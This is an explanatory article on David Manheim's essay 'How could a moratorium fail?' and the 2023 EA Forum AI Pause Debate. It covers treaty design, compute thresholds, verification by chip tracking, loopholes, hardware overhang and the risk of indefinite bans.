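# David Manheim's "How could a moratorium fail?" and the 2023 AI Pause Debate

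## The post, the debate and the moratorium Manheim proposed

"How could a moratorium fail?" is an essay on AI policy by David Manheim, a researcher at ALTER, an Israeli organisation that works on risks to humanity's long-term survival. He published it on 22 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The forum was near the end of a week of invited posts on whether the world should pause AI development. Manheim had helped open that week by proposing an international moratorium, an agreed and enforced ban on building specified kinds of AI system, which a governing body could relax once it judged those systems safe. In the later essay, he replies to people who expected such a ban to collapse or feared what would happen if it held.

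Manheim restates the proposal and sorts the objections into three groups: many plans for a moratorium will fail, failure would make matters worse, and success might be bad. He then lists the points on which he had changed his mind during the week. He ends by arguing that treaties take so long to negotiate that governments cannot wait for evidence that convinces every sceptic.

Few people responded to the essay. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page lists it with 49 points, which readers award by voting, and four comments. The most popular post of the week has 263 points, and the most discussed has 167 comments. One commenter on Manheim's essay backed a pause and pointed out that drug makers, architects and food companies already must satisfy a regulator before they can sell or build anything. Another comment was an automatic summary, and the remaining two were an exchange about wording.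 Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the debate, objected that he had never called treaties permanent, as Manheim's text implied he had. Manheim apologised and edited the line to make clear that it meant the treaties under discussion.

### From the open letter to the debate week

The argument over pausing had become public six months earlier, with an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Some 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to EA Crux Project's *The AI Pause Debate*, they wanted a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, had been out for eight days. In *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems*, Stern (2023) told supply managers that the signatories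 wanted a moratorium of at least six months on the further development and release of AI systems, which is much broader than a pause on training systems above one threshold.

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate week. He based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes a lead essay and then replies from invited critics. He planned to publish three posts together and then one a day, with the contributors commenting on each other's work. Eleven people agreed to take part. The blogger Scott Alexander summed up the debate on 10 October in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

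The three opening posts appeared on 16 September. *What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023) described what a moratorium should contain. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, predicted that a pause would do more harm than good. She thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, was going fairly well and needed advanced models to experiment on. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy proposed ways for governments to see what AI companies were building and to slow them down. He saw little use in a pause without such measures, and no use in one that ended with a return to business as usual.

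Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts followed on 17 September with an analysis of when slowing AI helps or hurts. On the 18th Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, took a stricter position in reply to Manheim, saying he would accept almost any details so long as the proposal really stopped progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Barnett, of the forecasting group Epoch AI, warned on the 19th of an indefinite pause, which could either have no end date or begin as a temporary pause that governments keep extending. Holly Elmore made the case for public campaigning on the 20th. Quintin Pope of Oregon State University argued on the 21st that AI already tends to concentrate power and that regulation should not add to this. Manheim's second post came next. On the 25th an anonymous researcher at a major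 AI lab argued for a conditional pause, which starts only when a system shows specified dangerous abilities and ends when specified safety conditions are met.

Manheim answers Belrose, Bensinger, Barnett and Elmore by name because they had already posted. The lab researcher had not, so the essay does not directly answer the case for a conditional pause. A direct answer came only in a later exchange of comments.

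Elmore's post drew the most votes in the debate. Effective altruists had long preferred to work quietly with companies and regulators, and Elmore thought they were neglecting a more powerful approach. As Alexander summarized her case, the public in most Western countries dislikes AI and wants it stopped, so people who share that aim should use protests, advertising and ordinary democratic pressure. She led a first protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, nine days after her post. The lab researcher argued against such campaigns, expecting companies under public pressure to focus on looking safe at the expense of technical safety work that is hard to explain to outsiders.

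The contributors did not debate each other much. Alexander remarked that most of them "posted their manifesto and went home", and the main exception was the long comment thread under Belrose's post. Manheim's second essay is somewhat unusual because most of it is a reply to other people.

### What the moratorium would contain

Manheim began by complaining that people were taking sides on a policy nobody had described. In *What's in a Pause?* he first described what a moratorium would allow. Governments would not withdraw existing systems. Academics could keep studying current models, and safety research could continue as long as it didn't involve building something dangerous. Developers could build a new system if they could reasonably show that it was low-risk, but he didn't specify how they would show this.

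The core of Manheim's proposal was a multilateral agreement covering countries and international corporations. It would sort future models into three classes, an approach he borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts applications of AI by risk. Developers could not build models in the unacceptable class. They would need approval for high-risk models but could deploy low-risk ones without it. Manheim did not say exactly which models belonged in each class, because he thought negotiators had to settle that. His examples of unacceptable models included self-driving software that targets pedestrians and AI that designs chemical or biological weapons. He also wanted caution about larger models in general, since their abilities can jump unpredictably and they "may be dangerous by default".

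A fixed list of banned systems would soon be out of date, so the agreement would need a standing body with the power to make and enforce decisions. The ban on each dangerous type of model would have no end date, but the body could lift it once safety experts agreed that systems of that type were safe enough. Manheim's second essay compares this process to building regulation. A builder submits plans, officials check them against the code before work starts, and inspectors visit before anyone moves in. Similarly, a developer would need a risk evaluation before training a model and safety tests before releasing it. The treaty would also need verification, a way for parties to check that others are complying, because a country or company might defect by continuing banned work while others stop.

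All of this would take years, and Manheim wanted governments to act at home in the meantime. He wanted them to require registration of any model larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers would report their training data, their methods for reducing bias and preventing misuse, and, in advance, the abilities they expected the model to have. He also wanted specific monitoring and human oversight for systems built to act on their own, such as AutoGPT, a program that had a language model work through tasks without step-by-step instructions. He suggested that model developers, application builders and users be jointly liable for misuse until better rules existed. This liability would also give companies a reason to help write clear rules.

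Manheim's boldest proposal was a trigger law. Every country would immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse approval had reviewed it. If negotiators had not set up such a body by then, the ban would cover all such systems until one existed. This would have given companies that wanted to build larger models a strong reason to want the treaty finished. But the design depends on many countries passing the law together. A country that passed it alone would be imposing the kind of unilateral halt that Manheim dismissed in the same post as ineffective and helpful to the least responsible developers.

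Manheim also did not say what "larger" meant. According to Alexander, participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level of their time. His example of a dividing line is GPT-4's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. OpenAI had not published that figure or the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Belrose expected companies to exploit whatever definition the law used, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Manheim's standing body could partly address this by revising the threshold, but only after someone had noticed the loophole.

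A reader of the first post raised a different objection. Manheim had cited present-day harms as a reason for urgency, including a specialised program that researchers had used to design toxic chemicals. The reader objected that pausing the largest language models would do nothing about such a program. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power in both cases. His reply supports monitoring, but it does not show that halting frontier training would reduce the harms he had listed, so the reader seems to have been right on this point.

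No country appears to have passed the trigger law. Posts under the EA Forum's *AI moratorium* tag, which run to September 2026, include two broadly similar American bills, both listed only as proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that September to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Forum users could have missed a law in a smaller country, but they are unlikely to have missed a ban by any of the main AI powers.

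### Why he did not want an immediate pause

Manheim wants a ban on dangerous AI, but he did not welcome a six-month pause on new models, for practical reasons. There were no clear criteria for what had to stop, the companies and governments whose cooperation it needed had not agreed, and nobody could monitor or enforce a halt. Brookings' *The Problems with a Moratorium on Training Large AI Systems* reaches a similar conclusion about the United States alone, where the government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance.

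Manheim allowed that a voluntary halt might have had some value as a signal, if companies could be trusted not to carry on as before and merely delay their releases a little. He credited the open letter with widening the range of policies that people would discuss, but called it a distraction as a proposal. By the second essay his view had hardened, and he wrote that any pause that ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then, would be "useless and damaging". Bensinger had been more favorable in his reply to the first post, calling a voluntary, temporary halt an obviously good idea that did not go far enough.

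### One word for several policies

Manheim wrote in the second essay that what surprised him most about the week was how misleading the terms were. Many opponents were attacking something that supporters had not proposed. Belrose, for example, had warned that AI might advance in a sudden, dangerous leap if the world stopped for a time and then removed all limits. Manheim agreed that it might, but told her that nobody was advocating this and that she was fighting a straw man.

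Manheim was right about the debate, because Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the letter's six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. But Belrose had not invented the idea. A six-month pause was the only version that tens of thousands of people had publicly endorsed. Manheim later partly conceded the point, writing that Barnett had persuaded him that a naive fixed-period pause was more likely than he had thought.

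Participants in the debate used "pause" loosely to mean any halt or slowdown of advanced AI development, from a voluntary six-month halt to a ban lasting decades. Alexander distinguished five positions.

| Position | What stops, and when | What ends it | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of the largest models, now | A date on the calendar | Nobody in the debate |
| Surgical pause | Work at the leading labs, just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals coming close to catching up | The anonymous lab researcher |
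| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | A regulator that can vet them | Manheim, Larsen |
| Total stop | All frontier development | Nothing planned | Bensinger, with Elmore close by |
| No pause | Nothing | – | Belrose |

An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Hardware overhang, a stock of better or more plentiful chips that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ends, is a strong objection to a simple pause. It is a weaker objection to having a regulator approve models one at a time, because the restrictions never all end at once.

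Elmore disliked the classification. In an email that Alexander printed, she said he had relied too much on the opponents for his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. Campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause, in which alignment research might succeed or governments might write effective rules, and which would at least keep people alive if alignment proved impossible. That purpose covers at least two rows of the table. She had also recommended "Pause AI" as a slogan because it was simple and hard to misread in a harmful way. The week's debate was evidence against the claim that it was hard to misread. The lab researcher, for example, thought Manheim was asking for an immediate, unconditional pause, and Manheim had to explain that he had proposed a delayed one that would last until there was a treaty. If specialists who had read each other's posts made such mistakes,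 voters and legislators were unlikely to do better with a two-word slogan.

Confusion about what "pause" and "moratorium" mean continued after the debate. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later forum post, tries again to distinguish a long-term moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from measures that only slow AI and that one country can adopt alone. The EA Forum's moratorium tag covers both temporary and permanent pauses. It also includes a July 2025 news item about the US Senate striking out an "AI moratorium", which was a proposed freeze on state laws regulating AI, nearly the opposite of what Manheim had in mind.

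Manheim had also misjudged his own side. During the week he discovered that a non-trivial group wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons, not the concerns about jobs or copyright he might have expected. Six days earlier, in *What's in a Pause?*, he had listed the survival of existing systems first among the points on which he saw widespread agreement.

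## Getting countries to agree and enforcing the rules

### No agreement

The moratorium could fail before it starts because the most important countries never sign it, as Belrose expected. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that any country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing development in secret. Governments might forgo those benefits if they all believed that alignment was as hard as the pessimists think, but Belrose saw little chance of persuading every one of them, especially if very powerful AI was only three to ten years away. She was not reassured by the treaty banning chemical weapons, because AI would give an army a far larger advantage than gas does. She expected governments to rush to build AI, as the major powers had rushed to build the atomic bomb.

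In the comments under her post, Gerald Monroe took the nuclear comparison further, arguing that nobody had stopped the great powers from getting the bomb and that Cold War arms limitation talks came only when both sides were tired of paying for their arsenals. He offered to bet Manheim up to $1,000 that the world had not effectively banned any very powerful technology with quick profits or military uses in the past 150 years.

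Manheim answered with the examples of CFCs (industrial gases that destroy ozone) and human cloning. He admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind, and Monroe's argument is stronger here. Industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals, at a higher price. Cloning would not give a government anything to use against a rival within a generation, and the United Nations declaration that Manheim cited is not binding. Under another post, a reader suggested vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Societies have mostly avoided these even though faster vaccines could be worth trillions of dollars. But forgoing such trials does not leave a country vulnerable to one that runs them.

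The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a closer parallel. Manheim asked whether anyone had thought it plausible when diplomats first proposed it, and few countries have built the bomb since. Monroe replied that powerful countries had made the bomb expensive for weaker ones, which is different from giving it up themselves. Under a moratorium, the leading AI powers would have to restrain themselves. In 2023 a moratorium had one advantage over nuclear disarmament, since hardly anyone yet had the systems it would ban. That advantage has shrunk because companies now sell many models far beyond GPT-4. A new treaty would have to set a higher limit or ban products already on sale.

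In the second essay, which *Pause For Thought* quotes at length, Manheim said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium was harder to get than he had argued. He still did not accept that getting one would take "a series of extremely improbable events", mainly because he expected countries to want to preserve the status quo.

Bensinger thought the debaters were giving feasibility too much weight. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he answered Manheim's point about missing support by saying that good ideas never gain support if people back only what others already back. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that when opponents admit human survival might depend on restraint, their position in the scenarios where it does amounts to "our plan is to die". These arguments are good reasons to try for an agreement, but they don't make one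 more likely to succeed.

Failing negotiations would probably keep producing declarations about human control without specifying which systems countries may not build or who may inspect them. That describes the diplomacy of autumn 2026 fairly well. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China would hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

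In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would be useful groundwork for verification, but the proposal does not include a ban.

The Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, contains one, which extends to any system with listed "precursor" traits. But it would bind only the United States. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is more pessimistic about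 all such efforts. It calls it a fragile assumption that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

### Agreement among only some countries

Belrose thought campaigners were most likely to get a pause in only a few Western countries, and most of her predictions are about that case. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment and get ahead. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign labs, often without leaving home. Relations between the two groups of countries would turn hostile, and those inside the pause might be tempted to start a war before their rivals got too far. She quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The early signs would be fairly easy to see, because chip orders, new data centres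 and job offers would start moving to countries outside the pause.

Manheim's straw-man complaint also applied here, since he wanted national rules only as a stopgap until there was a treaty. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a later dialogue on Alexander's blog, makes fun of the same confusion. In it, a supporter proposes a mutual, enforceable deal between America and China, and an opponent keeps objecting that America cannot pause alone.

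Belrose had a better answer than the opponent in the dialogue. She said that calling a measure a stopgap does not ensure that a global treaty will follow. If too few governments joined, campaigners would have to accept a pause by an inadequate coalition or give up on a pause altogether. Manheim did not fully meet this objection. He said that none of the steps he wanted immediately was a pause, since governments would only monitor computing power, enforce existing laws and commit to negotiating. Those steps would be safe even if the treaty never arrived. But in the same exchange he also called for action to stop larger and more dangerous models immediately, and that would not be safe without a treaty.

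Manheim would deal with countries that stay out by controlling their supply of chips. When a reader asked about states such as Iran, Russia and North Korea, he replied that none of them makes advanced chips or is close to the forefront of AI. He said that monitoring built into chips, together with restrictions on renting computing power, would leave them little chance of speeding up. A global moratorium would also give them less reason to try, he argued, because they would not need advanced AI to keep up with their rivals.

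This doesn't work for China, which has leading AI companies and a chip industry. Alexander thought export bans would slow China only until its own chips were good enough. After that, other countries would need "a diplomatic miracle" or coercion, perhaps like Israel's sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. Great powers that sabotage each other risk a wider conflict, so a treaty needs to include China.

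During the debate, Stein-Perlman said that one of the things he most wanted to know was how long China would need to catch up. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives a rough answer. It uses benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. The leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one was about six months behind. If Western companies stopped alone, they might lose their public lead in about three months. The true gap may be wider, because the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers might also slow down once they had nobody to learn from.

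### Halting without a treaty

Manheim said unilateral halts would be ineffective and would help the least responsible developers. He also thought outsiders would have no reason to believe an announced halt without assurances. Bensinger disputed all three points.

He pointed out that scientists had restricted their own research before without widespread cheating, as biologists did after the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Lying about a concrete and detailed promise to stop would take a conspiracy among many employees, so if Google's AI lab DeepMind made such a promise, he would easily be 75% confident that it had stopped, although reaching 95% might be hard. He also thought that a halt by the industry leaders could allow years to arrange an enforced one.

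He said that the advantage to irresponsible developers doesn't matter, to a first approximation. He expects that even the most careful lab would be unable to use smarter-than-human AI safely, so he sees no benefit in that lab getting there first. This reply depends on his pessimism, and anyone who gives a careful lab a decent chance of success has reason to side with Manheim.

Bensinger's own figure of 75% also implies that promises from several labs would provide little assurance. If five leading labs each promise to stop, and an observer is 75% confident in each one independently, the chance that all five have stopped is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* argues that each group can join, refuse openly, or pretend to join and carry on, so honest groups that heed a call to halt lose power to the pretenders. The essay predicts a hidden arms race among the most secretive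 organisations. Bensinger would accept part of this, since he agreed that relying on promises alone would eventually get everyone killed.

Manheim added that a company expecting a six-month halt would keep building data centres and preparing training data for its next model. But if a regulator might reject that model, the same spending would be risky.

Governments have used voluntary halts as a first step in arms control. According to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, a moratorium on testing or deploying a weapon binds a state politically but not legally. It can put pressure on other states to make the same commitment, which they may later turn into a treaty. It can also end quickly, and Russia said it would revoke its moratorium on short- and medium-range missiles if the United States deployed such missiles in Europe and Asia. This supports Bensinger's view that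 going first is valuable and Manheim's doubt that such a halt would last.

### Secret work inside member countries

Even a treaty signed by every important country could fail if labs or governments secretly broke it. Belrose predicted that illegal labs would appear in the countries that had paused, train models remotely on hardware abroad, and be less careful about safety than legal labs. Inspectors cannot easily monitor what researchers think or type, so most verification plans focus on chips. One commenter on her post proposed that governments require the few large chip makers and data-centre suppliers to build detection and remote off switches into their products.

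How hard it is to hide a forbidden training run depends on how many chips the run needs. Stein-Perlman put GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25. The H100, Nvidia's leading training chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. A large run achieves perhaps 40% of that rate, or 4×10^14 operations a second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform 4×10^18 operations a second and would complete 2×10^25 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The table repeats the calculation for other runs and numbers of chips.

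| Operations in the run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2×10^25 (about GPT-4) | 16 years | 19 months | 58 days |
| 10^28 | 7,900 years | 790 years | 79 years |

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about 7 megawatts before cooling. Monroe opposed a pause but suggested finding clusters of that size by their heat or power consumption. A thousand H100s use only 0.7 megawatts, less than many ordinary industrial sites, so a violator could use them to train a model comparable to GPT-4 in 19 months without the site standing out. To catch this, inspectors would need to know where the chips went after they left the factory and what their owners were using them for.

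Governments would also have to let inspectors in. One sceptic in the comments expected that the United States would never audit its secret national laboratories and China would never check anything, while both claimed to comply. Another reader replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency had obtained access for nuclear inspectors despite Cold War tensions, and that a country that expelled AI inspectors would signal that it had something to hide and could face sanctions or the threat of war. That is a fair answer about open refusal but a weaker one about concealment, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the agency inspected the sites Iraq had declared.

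More recent proposals are much more detailed than anything in the 2023 debate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended that governments build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development, and then use them. Later that year it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the rate used in the table, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the training limit.

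The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Chip tracking won't detect this research, because it may need little more than a few people and an idea. Researchers are still studying whether verification could work. On 30 July 2026, an EA Forum post announced a new paper under the heading "Is a pause enforceable?"

### Loopholes in the definition

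If the treaty defines the banned systems badly, a developer may be able to get around it without hiding anything. One way is to build models that use fewer parameters more efficiently. A commenter on Belrose's post described another, which would get around any limit on the size of a single run. A company could train a hundred specialised models, using 10^28 operations for each, and connect them in one data centre. Every run would be legal, but the combined system would have used 10^30 operations.

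Another reader suggested limiting each developer to perhaps one run a year near the threshold and requiring full financial records so that auditors could spot shell companies. These measures might work for companies but would be harder to apply to a government that was breaking its own rules.

Stein-Perlman proposed a higher limit. If dangerous AI would first appear in a run of 10^30 operations, a limit of 10^23 would be needlessly low, and it would be easy to evade because a hundred chips could reach it in a month (see the table). A limit of 10^28 would still delay the danger, and a run that size would occupy a million chips for more than nine months, which nobody could do secretly. But nobody knows where the danger begins. If it begins below 10^28, that limit would not prevent it, even though it would be easy to enforce. Stein-Perlman acknowledged this uncertainty and suggested a limit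 that starts around 10^26 and doubles every year, which might be more robust to mistakes.

Manheim wanted regulators to have discretion rather than rely on one number. They would review any design that showed promising progress towards general, human-level AI, whether or not it was a language model. For specialised systems that could help design viruses, he argued that countries could require reviews under their existing duty to prevent bioweapons development. Regulators with discretion can close loopholes faster than countries can amend a treaty, but governments also get more room to excuse their own projects. Tests of what models can do would give the clearest warning of a loophole. The definition would be wrong if models kept gaining dangerous abilities while every developer stayed under the limit.

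### Enforcement that does harm

Belrose also opposed a successful moratorium, because she thought enforcing one would very likely require a form of global government, which could become a permanent tyranny. When Manheim pressed her in the comments, she put the chance of tyranny at around 30–40% if the effort succeeded, compared with a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment.

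Her optimism about alignment matters less to this argument than it seems to. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a moratorium that removed that entire risk but carried a 30–40% chance of tyranny would still do more harm than good. Most people would therefore have to reject her tyranny estimate to support an effective moratorium, whatever they thought about alignment.

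Manheim asked Belrose whether she meant a new world body with military powers that stopped chip production, or a standard treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose said that her figure allowed some chance of the ordinary treaty, but that she had assumed global government would probably be necessary. Manheim disagreed, replying that people had raised the same fear about controlling nuclear weapons, and the world had mostly contained them without a dictatorship.

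Manheim also argued that treaties seldom backfire, even when they fall short. His example was the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. It did not prevent the Second World War, but he credited it with a huge change. He conceded that a weak treaty might get in the way of a stronger one later. That seems a more realistic danger than tyranny for an AI agreement made up of declarations.

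Pope worried about concentrated power within countries as well as at the international level. In Alexander's summary, *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* argues that AI systems may serve dictators and corporations more loyally than human subordinates do, and that they let people turn money or political power into intelligence more efficiently than before. Pope would support rules that helped small labs catch up or limited uses of AI that concentrate power, but he opposed rules that left advanced AI to a few supposedly safer companies. A ban that applied to everyone would avoid some of this concentration, but Manheim's approval process for high-risk models could favour companies that can afford long evaluations. Helping small labs catch up would make verification harder, because inspectors would have more places to watch.

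Alexander thought it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, as with the Kyoto climate agreement. Many people dislike AI enough to support banning it, but he expected them to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers or required their countries to surrender sovereignty to the United Nations. His answer is persuasive as long as a banned training run takes thousands of specialised chips, because governments can then leave ordinary computers alone. It would be less reassuring if training methods and hardware improved so much that inspectors had to watch ordinary computers too.

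## How long a moratorium lasts and what happens when it ends

Even if countries agree on a moratorium and comply with it, it could fail by ending too suddenly or by never ending. These failures are connected, because a government that expects a dangerous jump in AI ability when the moratorium ends has a reason to keep it in place.

### How an overhang builds up

When a pause starts, developers stop training larger models, but chip makers keep improving their designs and buyers keep filling data centres with chips, perhaps to run models already on sale. When governments lift the ban, a developer can train its next model on the hardware that has accumulated. AI then improves in one step instead of several, and researchers never get to study the models in between. The world still gets advanced AI later than it would have without the pause, but it has less time to work with nearly dangerous systems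 before dangerous ones arrive.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through a pause of *t* years, quarterly sales at the end would be 2.5^*t* times what they were at the start, or about 1.6 times after six months, 6 times after two years and 98 times after five. The total stock of chips grows about as fast. Another entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

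A six-month pause would therefore create little overhang. It would also stop very little, since *Pause For Thought* reports that most people in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The five-year figure is more worrying, and better software would add to it. Manheim warned of an "algorithmic overhang", in which companies spend the pause on other machine-learning research and then combine the results in much larger models. If training methods also became 2.7 times more efficient each year, a rate discussed below, the 98-fold increase would be equivalent to an increase of about 14,000-fold.

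The 98-fold figure assumes that a pause on training does not slow chip sales. Annual growth had already fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023, and if it dropped to 1.5-fold, sales after five years would be only about 8 times higher. But sales would probably not collapse, because much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, and a moratorium like Manheim's would let companies keep selling and running existing models.

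A treaty could also cap chip production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading systems to yearly 1.6-fold increases in both the number of chips and the performance of each chip. If the same split holds for all AI chips, freezing the number made each year would cut the five-year figure from 98 to about 10. Chips would still accumulate, so a treaty would have to stop advanced chip production altogether to prevent any overhang.

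Regulators could instead spread out the jump by raising the limit on training in steps, but this would be slow. Suppose a five-year pause has left hardware 98 times ahead of the limit, and regulators then raise the limit fourfold a year. That is roughly the rate at which companies had been increasing the training compute of notable models, according to a figure quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap would shrink only 1.6-fold a year and take almost ten years to close. Until then, companies would own more computing power than they could legally use for training.

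Belrose doubted that governments would be so patient. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that AI progress in countries outside the pause limits how long it can last. As those countries catch up, political pressure grows to lift the pause as soon as possible, which makes it difficult to lift gradually. She also expected public debate about when to lift it to have almost nothing to do with the state of safety research.

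Belrose feared that governments under pressure would restart AI development in a hurry, with years of new chips available, whatever they had planned. Manheim replied that nobody was proposing to stop for a time and then remove all limits, but this does not fully answer a concern about what governments would do under pressure. Manheim also wrote in the second essay that any treaty would let its members continue if countries outside it were clearly racing to build AI. He meant to reassure people who feared that countries obeying the rules would fall behind, but members who used this exemption would be restarting in the way Belrose feared. The danger is much smaller if all the leading AI countries have signed.

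### Have other technologies caught up suddenly after a pause?

After the debate, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of overhang in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* His short answer to the title question was "No." He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, looking for a clear trend followed by a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then rapid catching up because of better inputs.

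The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, although they did not quite reach the old trend. Heninger noted that few people put much money into land speed records. If the records had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier.

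Other cases fitted less well. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators slowed and then leapt, but for technical reasons specific to each. When the United States ended its prohibition of alcohol in 1933, producers could use 13 years of improvements in industrial methods, yet Americans drank less than they had before the ban. This example is weak because Heninger could not find good data on production costs.

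One reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 largely ended new battleship construction, and the treaty limits expired in 1936. Designers kept improving aircraft throughout. The United States had seven full-sized aircraft carriers when it entered World War II, and it built 27 more and over 100 smaller ones. Heninger found an apparent overhang in the American navy's tonnage, perhaps one in the Italian navy's, and none in the other great powers' navies. He decided that the data were too unreliable to use and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Another reader added that America would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan.

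The war seems to explain the carriers better than the end of the treaty does. But the case is a useful warning about timing, because an AI treaty that collapsed during an international crisis would free governments to build AI just when they most wanted to.

Heninger suggested several reasons why examples are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because when it is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and the industry that opposed it has less money. A ban also dispels the hype that attracts investors and skilled staff, and makers of the key input lose customers. The point about hype applies less to AI now, because developers could keep earning money from existing models. A reader objected that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has had its own overhangs, in which researchers quickly beat records once better hardware let them try known methods. No ban caused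 those delays, but they are more relevant to AI than racing cars are.

Heninger concluded that overhang was plausible but should not be the default expectation. His evidence makes a sudden jump look less likely than one would expect from the arithmetic. But part of his explanation is that bans tend to stay in place, which is less reassuring to anyone who wants a moratorium to end.

### A ban that nobody lifts

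In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

Barnett described three routes to this outcome. Governments could write a lasting ban into law, as many have for human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to phase it out. Or they could regulate so strictly that development stops in practice, as with nuclear power in the United States, where companies may legally build plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

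Manheim acknowledged that some moratoriums end quickly. His examples were a 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, a 2014 halt to research that gives viruses new abilities, and a partial American halt to genetic screening in 2013. He contrasted these with the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a 1963 treaty made lasting, and with the bans on cloning and on editing genes that children inherit.

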